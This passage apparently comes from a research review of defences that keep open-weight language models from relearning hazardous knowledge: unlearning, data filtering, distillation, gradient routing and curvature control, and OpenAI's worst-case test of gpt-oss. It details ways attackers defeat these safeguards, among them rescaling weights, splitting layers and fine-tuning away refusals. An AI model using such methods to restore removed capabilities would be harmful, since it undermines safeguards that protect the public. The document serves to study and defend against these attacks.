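The information measure also fails to distinguish this model from one that gradient descent cannot repair. Suppose the output is $abX$, with weights $a$ and $b$. At both $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ the output is always zero, so all information about the label is lost. One gradient step from $(0,1)$ can reach $(1,1)$, which is a perfect model, but at $(0,0)$ both gradients are zero and the weights never change. Starting at $(0,0)$ is a weak defence, since an attacker can add a little random noise to the weights and then train as usual, but the example shows that two equally thorough removals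 can have very different recovery times.

Recovery time can also vary even when the model retains all of the information. Rosati and colleagues consider a one-number model trained on a single harmful example with label $+1$ or $-1$ and many harmless examples with label 0. Each harmless example after the harmful one shrinks the number towards zero, but the number's sign still reveals the harmful example's label. Recovery is only slightly slower in this toy case. With a step size of 0.1 throughout and a target loss of 0.01, it takes 18 steps if the harmful example came last and 19 if fifty harmless ones followed it. In a test on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the target material came later in training.

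A second experiment, with Pythia-160M, is a more realistic version of the one-step example. The researchers froze the model and added a small classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. They then set one of the classifier's matrices to zero, so that the layer they tested produced the same output for every article. Fine-tuning that matrix alone usually brought accuracy to 70% in one step. This is weaker evidence about removal than it looks, because only the tested layer had lost the information about the topics. The frozen model still had the features it needed, and the file still contained another matrix trained on the task. The model would therefore fail Deeb and Roger's condition, which applies to all the weights.

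### Rescaling without changing any output

The same group's broader argument relies on the fact that many different sets of weights give exactly the same model. To compare two tokens, a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies one token's activation by a matrix of query weights and the other's by a matrix of key weights, then takes the dot product of the results. Multiplying all the query weights by $\alpha$ and all the key weights by $1/\alpha$ leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel.

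Training does not stay the same. Take the simplest case, a product $ab$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that product. After rescaling, the weights are $a'=\alpha a$ and $b'=b/\alpha$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $a'$ by $-\eta g b/\alpha$. In terms of the original weight, $a=a'/\alpha$, that is

$$\Delta a=-\frac{\eta g b}{\alpha^2},\qquad\text{and likewise}\qquad \Delta b=-\alpha^2\,\eta g a$$

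With $\alpha=8$, the first weight moves 64 times more slowly than before and the second 64 times faster. This calculation holds for plain gradient descent. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight need a separate analysis.

Rescaling is reversible, so it cannot add or remove information. A certificate based on mutual information therefore gives the same number of steps for every rescaled version, and that number cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest one:

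$$B(\gamma(\theta))\ \le\ \min_{\alpha}\ \tau(\theta_\alpha;\mathcal{A})$$

An attacker who holds the weights can rescale the query and key weights in one pass, without data or training. A guarantee therefore has to hold for the version that fine-tunes fastest among those the attacker can reach. A developer who tests only the published version may be measuring resistance that depends on how its weights happen to be scaled.

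Rosati and colleagues tested this on BERT-Tiny, a language model with two transformer layers. They trained it to recognise four news topics, then made it unlearn the difference between world and business news while keeping sports and science. The unlearning pushed activations on world and business articles towards those on randomly chosen sports and science articles. Accuracy on the unwanted topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4% (chance is 50%), and accuracy on the retained topics was 96.3%. The attacker then fine-tuned all the weights until accuracy on the unwanted topics reached 75% and the loss fell to 0.5.

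| Model | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearned, average of three runs | 252 |
| Unlearned, first run | 280 |
| Same model, rescaled with $\alpha=32$ | 25 |
| Pretrained, never trained on the topics | 75 |
| Random weights | more than 1,000 |

The rescaled model gave the same outputs as the unlearned one before the attack, and the attacker used the same data in the same order on both. Rescaling still made recovery eleven times faster. The unlearned model had looked harder to attack than a model never trained on the topics, but after rescaling it was easier to attack than that model.

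The size of the effect is uncertain because only one run compared the two versions. In both cases the highest of three learning rates worked best, so a higher rate might have shortened either attack. The model that never learned the topics is also an imperfect comparison, since it scored only 34.1% on the topics that the unlearned model had kept. In another small test, on Pythia-14M, recovery took between 865 and 1,825 steps across six scales. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues, and this changed which relearned faster.

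Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a related fault in a certificate for a different property, how well a model's predictions hold up under small disturbances. The certificate depends on an estimate of how flat the loss is around the trained weights. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer leaves all predictions unchanged but can make the estimate arbitrarily large. Opazo fixes this by centring the rows first, which gives the smallest estimate among all equivalent versions of the weights. A resistance certificate would need a similar step, using the equivalent version that the attacker can fine-tune fastest as the reference.

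### What removal still guarantees

The negative result rules out a certificate based on information alone. Removing information can still slow an attack, for instance by raising the attacker's starting loss or removing features that would have made relearning easy. Rosati and colleagues state this, and ask only that any guarantee also include assumptions about how the attack proceeds.

Removal also gives complete protection in one important case. Suppose the weights hold no information about an answer $Y$, and neither does anything else the attacker has, even in combination with the weights. Then no amount of fine-tuning, rescaling or steering can extract it, because computation cannot create information about $Y$ that its inputs lack. In symbols, if $E$ is everything else the attacker uses,

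$$I(\mathcal{A}(\theta,E);Y)\ \le\ I(\theta,E;Y)=0$$

This bound does not apply to the one-step attack because that attack's training examples contain the answer. The value of removal therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can find the removed material elsewhere. Both the bound and the definition of removal it relies on suit isolated facts better than a whole scientific field.

### Slowing the attack with curvature

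If resistance to fine-tuning depends on how an attack proceeds, a developer could try to control that process directly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by changing the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes with the weights.

The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(Lu^2+mv^2)$, with $L$ much larger than $m$, shows why curvature matters. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta L$ and $v$ by $1-\eta m$. If $\eta$ is greater than $2/L$, $u$ grows at every step and training diverges. At the safer size of $1/L$, $v$ shrinks by only a fraction $m/L$ per step, so the number of steps needed to reduce $v$ grows in proportion to $L/m$. Raising $L$ forces the attacker to take smaller steps, until the computer's limited numerical precision makes them useless.

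Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. It breaks a weight matrix down into separate directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, then inserts a new layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The researchers prove that the largest curvature in the network is at least

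$$s\,p\,q\,\cos\phi\,\cos\psi$$

Here $s$ is the largest singular value of the altered matrix, and $p$ and $q$ are singular values of the parts of the network on either side of it. The two cosines measure how well these parts line up with the altered matrix. If they line up badly, the bound is close to zero and guarantees little, so the researchers recommend altering several layers and many singular values.

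To get from curvature to recovery time, they use two standard results about smooth losses. With $D$ the distance from the released weights to a solution, plain gradient descent brings the gradient below a size $g$ within about

$$\frac{L^2D^2}{g^2}$$

steps. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, a faster method due to Nesterov gets within $\ell$ of the lowest loss in about $\sqrt{2LD^2/\ell}$ steps. Multiplying $L$ by 10,000 multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by 100.

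But both numbers are upper bounds on the steps an attacker needs, while a certificate requires a lower bound that holds for every attack against a particular model. An attack can be much faster than the worst case, and moderate increases in curvature sometimes helped the attacker in Rosati and colleagues' tests. With the Muon optimiser at its highest learning rate, relearning hazardous biology took an average of 316 steps on the unprotected model and 140 with $\alpha=1{,}000$.

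SpecDef worked much better at higher values of $\alpha$. The researchers applied it to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology with ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, every run at all five learning rates diverged within about 13 steps, and accuracy stayed near 20%. SpecDef changed scores on general tests by about a point at most. At the highest learning rate in the same comparison, attackers needed an average of 23 steps to pass 60% on an RMU model and 66 steps on a TAR model.

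In these figures, a ruined model counts as a success for the defence, and the attacker in the main tests doesn't try to undo SpecDef. Undoing it is easy because the inserted layer sits directly next to the altered one, and anyone who holds the weights can multiply the two matrices to get the original back. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present SpecDef as secure.

### Why hiding the change would not help

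The second main theorem in the same paper covers the case where a developer disguises the altered layers so that an attacker cannot simply merge them. If the largest singular value in the network is $M$, an attacker can split each layer into $k$ layers and reduce the largest singular value to $M^{1/k}$, again without changing the outputs. For example, if $M$ is one million and $k=3$, no layer has a singular value above 100 after the split. The number of layers the attacker must add grows only with the logarithm of the developer's factor.

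A test of this used the same Llama model with SpecDef applied to one layer. The table gives the number of fine-tuning steps needed to reach about 60% on WMDP-Bio.

| Layers the attacker adds | $\alpha=10^5$ | $\alpha=10^6$ | $\alpha=10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | failed | failed | failed |
| 1 | 130 | failed | failed |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | failed |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Protecting every layer increased the memory and time the attack needed. On SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger to overcome $\alpha=10^5$ and ten times larger for $\alpha=10^7$. At $\alpha=10^7$, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Increases like these might matter for a very large model, but they would not stop a well-funded attacker.

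Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about the network and its data, altering the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. They conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot provide security against a capable attacker. They still see a use for it when there is no attacker, such as preventing ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally removing safeguards.

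Another drawback of SpecDef is that it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a main reason to publish weights. *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, is about controlling fine-tuning on specific kinds of data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the guarantees in both curvature papers hold under specified attack assumptions, so neither covers everything a weight holder might do.

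*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) also proposes a method intended to be selective. It raises the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest ($L/m$ in the two-weight example), for the harmful task and keeps it low for the original one. But the condition number depends on how the weights are scaled. In a simple linear model, an attacker with the harmful data can usually calculate a rescaling that makes the curvature equal in every direction, which removes the obstacle.

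*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes a longer recovery time the goal of unlearning. It proves that, for gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, the delay is never negative and never exceeds a certain limit. An attacker can use the upper limit to work out how much effort is sure to be enough. The lower limit is zero, so it doesn't guarantee the developer any delay. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models do not have.

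### Blocking some directions of training

Other defences try to block the directions in which harmful fine-tuning would move the weights, without changing the overall speed of training. *Safety Anchor* (2026) proves that if a defence blocks some set of directions, a direction chosen at random from the remainder will almost certainly still reduce the harmful loss a little. This holds even for the smallest possible LoRA update, and larger updates give the attacker more freedom. The proof does not show that such steps add up to full recovery, but in the paper's experiments they consistently did.

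Ordinary fine-tuning can also drift into blocked directions without anyone intending it. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), keeping training updates away from the directions that matter for safety works only temporarily, because the curvature of the loss bends the path back towards them. In its analysis, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage. This theory describes how safety training wears off and does not directly concern removed knowledge.

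*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to unlearning. It treats the network as a linear function of its weights and proves that unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, which account for most of the variation in activations on the forget set. Relearning restores those directions fastest. The paper therefore proposes unlearning in the minor directions, where the gradients from different relearning texts tend to cancel out. The proof assumes that the attacker's texts have the same dominant directions as the forget set, but an attacker may choose texts that do not.

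### Certified unlearning and relearning

Research on privacy has produced a different kind of guarantee, which compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the data. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) gives the usual definition. An unlearning method is certified if, for every possible set $T$ of models,

$$\Pr[\theta_{\text{unlearned}}\in T]\ \le\ e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_{\text{retrained}}\in T]+\delta$$

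where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. The probabilities are over the randomness in training and unlearning. The definition does not mention relearning, but it has a consequence for it. Let $T$ be the set of models on which a particular attack succeeds within $t$ steps. Then

$$\Pr[\text{attack on unlearned model succeeds}]\ \le\ e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{attack on retrained model succeeds}]+\delta$$

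With $\epsilon=0.1$, an attack that works within 100 steps on 10% of retrained models can work that quickly on at most about 11% of unlearned ones, plus $\delta$. This bound holds for any attack, including one that rescales the weights first or trains on the deleted documents. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) similarly notes that its privacy guarantee survives later fine-tuning on retained data, because no further processing of a model can weaken the guarantee.

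Certified unlearning is the closest thing in the literature to a guarantee against someone who holds the weights, but developers can't yet use it to remove hazardous knowledge from a large language model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) achieves certification without assumptions about the loss, by fine-tuning on the retain set with added noise, but leaves more complex architectures and better scaling to future work. Certification also applies only to a specified list of training documents, so a developer would have to identify every document that teaches the hazardous subject. The model would keep anything it could learn from documents left off the list.

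Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that an unlearned model resists fine-tuning as well as a model retrained without the documents. It doesn't set a minimum recovery time. If every retrained model relearns the subject within 100 steps, the inequality allows every unlearned model to do so too. Finding out how well a retrained model resists requires training one and attacking it.

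## Models pretrained without the hazardous material

Unlearning is meant to approximate a model trained without the forget set. A developer who plans ahead can train and publish that model instead. It has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject and needs suitable texts to do so.

Filtering the pretraining data does not guarantee protection, because a filter misses some hazardous documents and a model may be able to work out part of what was removed from the documents that remain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., ICLR 2026) tests how well models trained on filtered data resist an attacker.

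### Two filters and what they removed

O'Brien and colleagues built their filters from the WMDP forget set, a collection of 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. A language model processed 15,231 of these papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A program flags any training document that contains at least two of the 6,178 terms on the final blocklist.

On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The false positives are unsurprising, since the list includes terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

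A second filter can keep some of the harmless documents that the first one flags. It is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a flagged document contains the target knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 documents, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that it would also recognise the subject outside scientific journals.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text and ended with 50 billion tokens that included more science and question answering. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document in both stages. The "weak" filter did this only in the first stage and used the classifier in the second. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated some of the remaining documents.

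| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first stage (%) | 0 | 8.42 | 8.42 |
| Documents removed, second stage (%) | 0 | 9.36 | 4.96 |
| WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions (%) | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio without visible options (%) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests (%) | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Across the other three tests, the three models' average scores were 59.0%, 58.3% and 59.2%.

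Building the filters and running the classifier on flagged documents in both stages took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The larger drawback is that the developer must decide what to remove before training. Casper and colleagues point out that a filter's mistakes may show up only at the end of a long training run, and that the developer may then have to start again.

The filtered models scored about as well as chance when questions came without answer options. They did better when the options were included, even on the questions that other models could not guess. Filtering might have removed practice with multiple-choice questions as well as biology. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents with no blocked biology. Both scores rose by about two points, leaving the weakly filtered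 model ten points behind, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

The unfiltered model was also weak in biology. The researchers stopped scaling up its training once it reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, and on a version of the test without visible answer options it scored only 12 points higher than the strongly filtered model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size, scored 46.3% on that same version. A more capable model might learn more from the documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

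### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forget set, which gave the attacker the papers that the filters were designed to catch. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice with full-parameter fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. Each run made two passes through the papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected with representation rerouting, alone or combined with latent adversarial training.

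The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the unfiltered model and both versions of rerouting. The paper's main text plots accuracy during the attack but gives no final percentages, so the ranking is clearer than how much biology the filtered models learned. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences.

Harmless fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that the filtered models contained no hidden hazardous knowledge. Training on Wikipedia text quickly made rerouting ineffective but did not change the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. Many unlearned models regain hazardous knowledge after this kind of training.

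O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance is modest in absolute terms, because extra training steps cost an attacker very little. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting good training texts, which they think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Their attack does not test this, because it used texts that specialists had already collected.

### Why activation attacks worked only with visible options

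The researchers also attacked the models' activations. They optimised perturbations at five layers to make a model answer 32 biology questions correctly, then applied the same perturbations to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the answer options were shown, but failed when they were not.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. When a question lists four options, a perturbation can raise the score by making the model favour longer or more technical answers. This preference helps much less when no options are shown, because the model then has to assign a high probability to the right answer.

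Researchers scored most attacks on unlearned models with the answer options visible. If an activation attack raises the score of a model that never saw the material, a similar gain in an unlearned model is weak evidence that the attack recovered knowledge. A filtered model would be a useful control in those experiments.

Rerouting did better than filtering against the activation attack with visible options and against prompts that included 16 questions with their answers. Combining the two methods made the models more resistant to both attacks. A filtered model can still read and use hazardous text in its prompt, but rerouting can interfere with this.

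### The rescaling challenge

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the central result. They rescaled the query and key weights of the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* by a factor $\alpha$, which changes the speed of fine-tuning but not the outputs. They concluded that the reported resistance was "simply" an artefact of how the weights happened to be scaled.

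The attack trained each model on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on the other 100. Training took one pass, or 293 steps of plain gradient descent. Each attack was repeated three times, with the questions in a different order each time.

| Model | Scale $\alpha$ | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions (%) | Final accuracy, held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
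| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Once rescaled, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model on the training questions, and at a scale of 1/24 the unfiltered model became slower than the filtered one. A step count measured at only one scale is therefore a poor measure of how much protection filtering gives.

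The stronger conclusion does not follow, mainly because the comparison was uneven. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model in a way that sped up the attack, but ran the unfiltered model only at its original scale and at one that slowed the attack. By their own argument, a guarantee has to hold for the version an attacker can fine-tune fastest. A fair test would use the fastest scale for each model, and the attack might then again be faster on the unfiltered model. All four conditions also used the same learning rate. An attacker would tune it, which might have produced some of the speed-up without rescaling.

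Even with this advantage, the filtered model finished six points behind on the held-out questions. That gap is also uncertain, because each accuracy was measured on only 100 questions and has a standard error of about five points. All three runs used the same questions, so repeating the attack did little to reduce this error. The 8.7-point gain from rescaling the filtered model is uncertain for the same reason.

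The test is also a poor measure of the models' biology knowledge. The equal scores on the training questions show how well the models learned answers that the attacker had given them. The held-out questions came from the full benchmark and included some that models can guess from the answer options, so the rescaled filtered model's 54.0% could mostly reflect test-taking skill. Some held-out questions may also overlap with the training questions. The version without visible options, where filtering had looked strongest, would have been more informative.

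The slowed unfiltered model's score was also oddly low. It finished at 42.7% on the held-out questions, though O'Brien and colleagues had measured it at 52.8% on the full benchmark before any attack, and rescaling does not change a model's answers. Unless those 100 questions were unusually hard or the prompt was different, training made the model worse at the test. The drop looks more like damage from badly scaled training than resistance due to missing knowledge.

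The two studies also used very different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, while the re-test trained on quiz questions for 293 steps. In the body of their paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own runs and training budget. Settling the matter would require repeating the longer attack on both models at several scales, with a tuned learning rate and no visible answer options. Until then, the results give stronger support to the claim that filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights than to any particular estimate of how many steps it takes to put it back.

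### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering does not help a developer who has already trained a model on the hazardous material, but distillation may. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its outputs should contain little information about that subject, even if the knowledge is still in its weights. A student that starts from random weights is trained only on those outputs, so it should learn little of that knowledge.

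Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why the starting weights matter. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. Next they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, using as the loss

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

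where $p_k$ is the oracle's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree exactly, and in this experiment it came close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialised student in the same way.

All three models now behaved almost identically, and by the usual definition, unlearning had succeeded in the bilingual model. But when the researchers fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the student that started from random weights, which learned at about the same speed as the oracle. The same thing happened with models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. These results show directly that matching a retrained model's outputs does not remove knowledge from the weights.

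A developer does not normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with unlearned models as teachers. They used gradient difference, RMU, and a method that makes the model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible. In every case the fresh student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. However, a student can inherit both incomplete forgetting and damage to other abilities from its teacher. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still answered 6.8% of the forgotten problems correctly and only 62% of those it was meant to keep, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the uncertainty method.

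Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering has to classify all of it. But training a fresh student takes about as much computation as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

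Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the rescaling factor) sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation from the undamaged model then repairs the student. With larger values of $\alpha$, the student was more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain. This saves computation only for a developer who already has a trained model, because the figure excludes the original pretraining.

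The evidence is much weaker for hazardous biology. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise. It slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original pretraining used.

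The lack of noise may matter too. With $\beta=0$, the damage step only multiplies every weight by 0.75, which erases nothing because dividing by 0.75 restores the original weights. Any removal therefore has to happen during the repair, which was short in this test. A developer who wants the benefit of distillation would do better to start from random weights, especially if they already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one.

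### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also train on the hazardous documents but steer what the model learns from them into a small set of weights, which they delete before publication. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach. Its largest test used a model of 0.7 billion parameters and steered what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into 80 units in each of the first eight layers.

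After deleting those units, the researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of general training and then retrained it on two texts from the WMDP forget set. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on the forget set, compared with 0.032 on general text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the model typically gave the correct next token in the forget set about 17% less probability than before the deletion. The larger increase in loss on the forget set shows that the deletion was selective, but retraining on only two texts is a very weak attack.

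The method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, called selective gradient masking, extends this to the whole network. It reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units in each layer for the target subject, then treats training documents in one of three ways:

- For documents labelled as the target subject, it computes the gradients as usual but updates only the reserved weights.
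- For some documents labelled as harmless, it switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
- For everything else, it trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer hopes that these weights will also hold most of what the model learns from target documents the labels missed, because they already respond to the subject. In support of this, gradient measurements on a trained model showed that unlabelled text on the target subject updated the reserved weights much more strongly than other text did.

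They measured how much knowledge ended up in the wrong place by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is a leakage of

$$\frac{0.965}{144}\approx 0.007$$

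Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. The method's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continued in much larger models, the method would be valuable where labels are unreliable, but that is a long extrapolation.

The more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model had less knowledge of biology than two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and one trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. It retained more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the second, more strictly filtered model. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

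Under fine-tuning, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to relearn biology, while the weakly filtered model took 325. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from being slightly worse at everything. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early to match its general ability, the two relearned at the same pace in the later part of the attack. The models were too small for WMDP, so *Beyond Data Filtering* reports only how well they predict text.

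One training run can produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced model for publication, as long as the full model stays private.

### Which kinds of knowledge filtering can keep out

Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that filtering out text on a whole field of science or engineering can build lasting safeguards, while filtering out toxic text or examples of harmful requests does not.

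O'Brien and colleagues tested the second case on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models trained by another group, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests and answers for about 1,200 steps, and the filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one. When they instead put examples of compliance in the prompt, the filtered model was substantially easier to break.

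They suggest that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that has not read them usually cannot produce it. Rudeness, or willingness to answer a harmful request, requires no special information, and a model can pick it up from a few examples. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model learn to refuse it. This explanation fits the results, but the two experiments differed in model size and training as well as in what the filters removed.

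Filtering does not suit every technical subject. Casper and colleagues report that it failed for some niche scientific topics and that OpenAI found it ineffective in gpt-oss. A narrow topic may be harder to keep out because the model still learns the surrounding field, which could let it infer what is missing or learn it from a few texts. Removing the surrounding field would remove more useful knowledge. The same problem arises in computer security, where attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

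## Developers' worst-case tests and modified models in circulation

The models most people download come from companies, which decide for themselves what to test before publishing the weights. Many have reported only how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests. OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

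### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The researchers worked on a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised data and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. A million dollars is nearly 15,000 times what the most compute-intensive attack by O'Brien and colleagues would cost at two dollars per processor-hour.

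They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and the training rewards some of them, in this case those that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to use a web browser while answering. The training data included public question sets such as WMDP-Bio, OpenAI's own datasets, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. OpenAI included the protocols because the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding errors.

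On a test of written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused. The fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3, its closed model, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run four more tests. On average across these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

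Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology at the time, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools. The comparison therefore overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to those models, which does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk.

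Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. Training on 264 challenges from hacking competitions produced a small gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too soon.

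OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The company says this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### Why the verdict can expire

OpenAI assumed that its safeguards would fail and measured the danger that remained. A new way to remove refusals would not change the result, but a better way to train the model might. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple and they did no further pretraining. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can apply later methods and tools to it. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter, and only trials with human participants can measure how much the model helps people.

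The verdict also depends on which other models exist. If a developer releases any model that scores at most three points above the best open model available, ten successive releases could raise the best score by 30 points without breaking that rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

### What halving the biology data showed

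OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned in pretraining by filtering out hazardous content, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halving the data from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. The two had similar general abilities, so o4-mini should have done better in biology if the extra data mattered, but it did about the same.

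Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but the experiment was a weak test of filtering. If each document had a 50% chance of being removed, a fact that appears in ten documents would disappear entirely only about one time in a thousand. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their strong filter flagged. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in more than their biology data.

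Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result might be good news in one respect, because attackers may not gain much from further pretraining on biology. But they did not try such pretraining, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the steps that could have made their fine-tuned model more capable.

### The gap between released and stripped models

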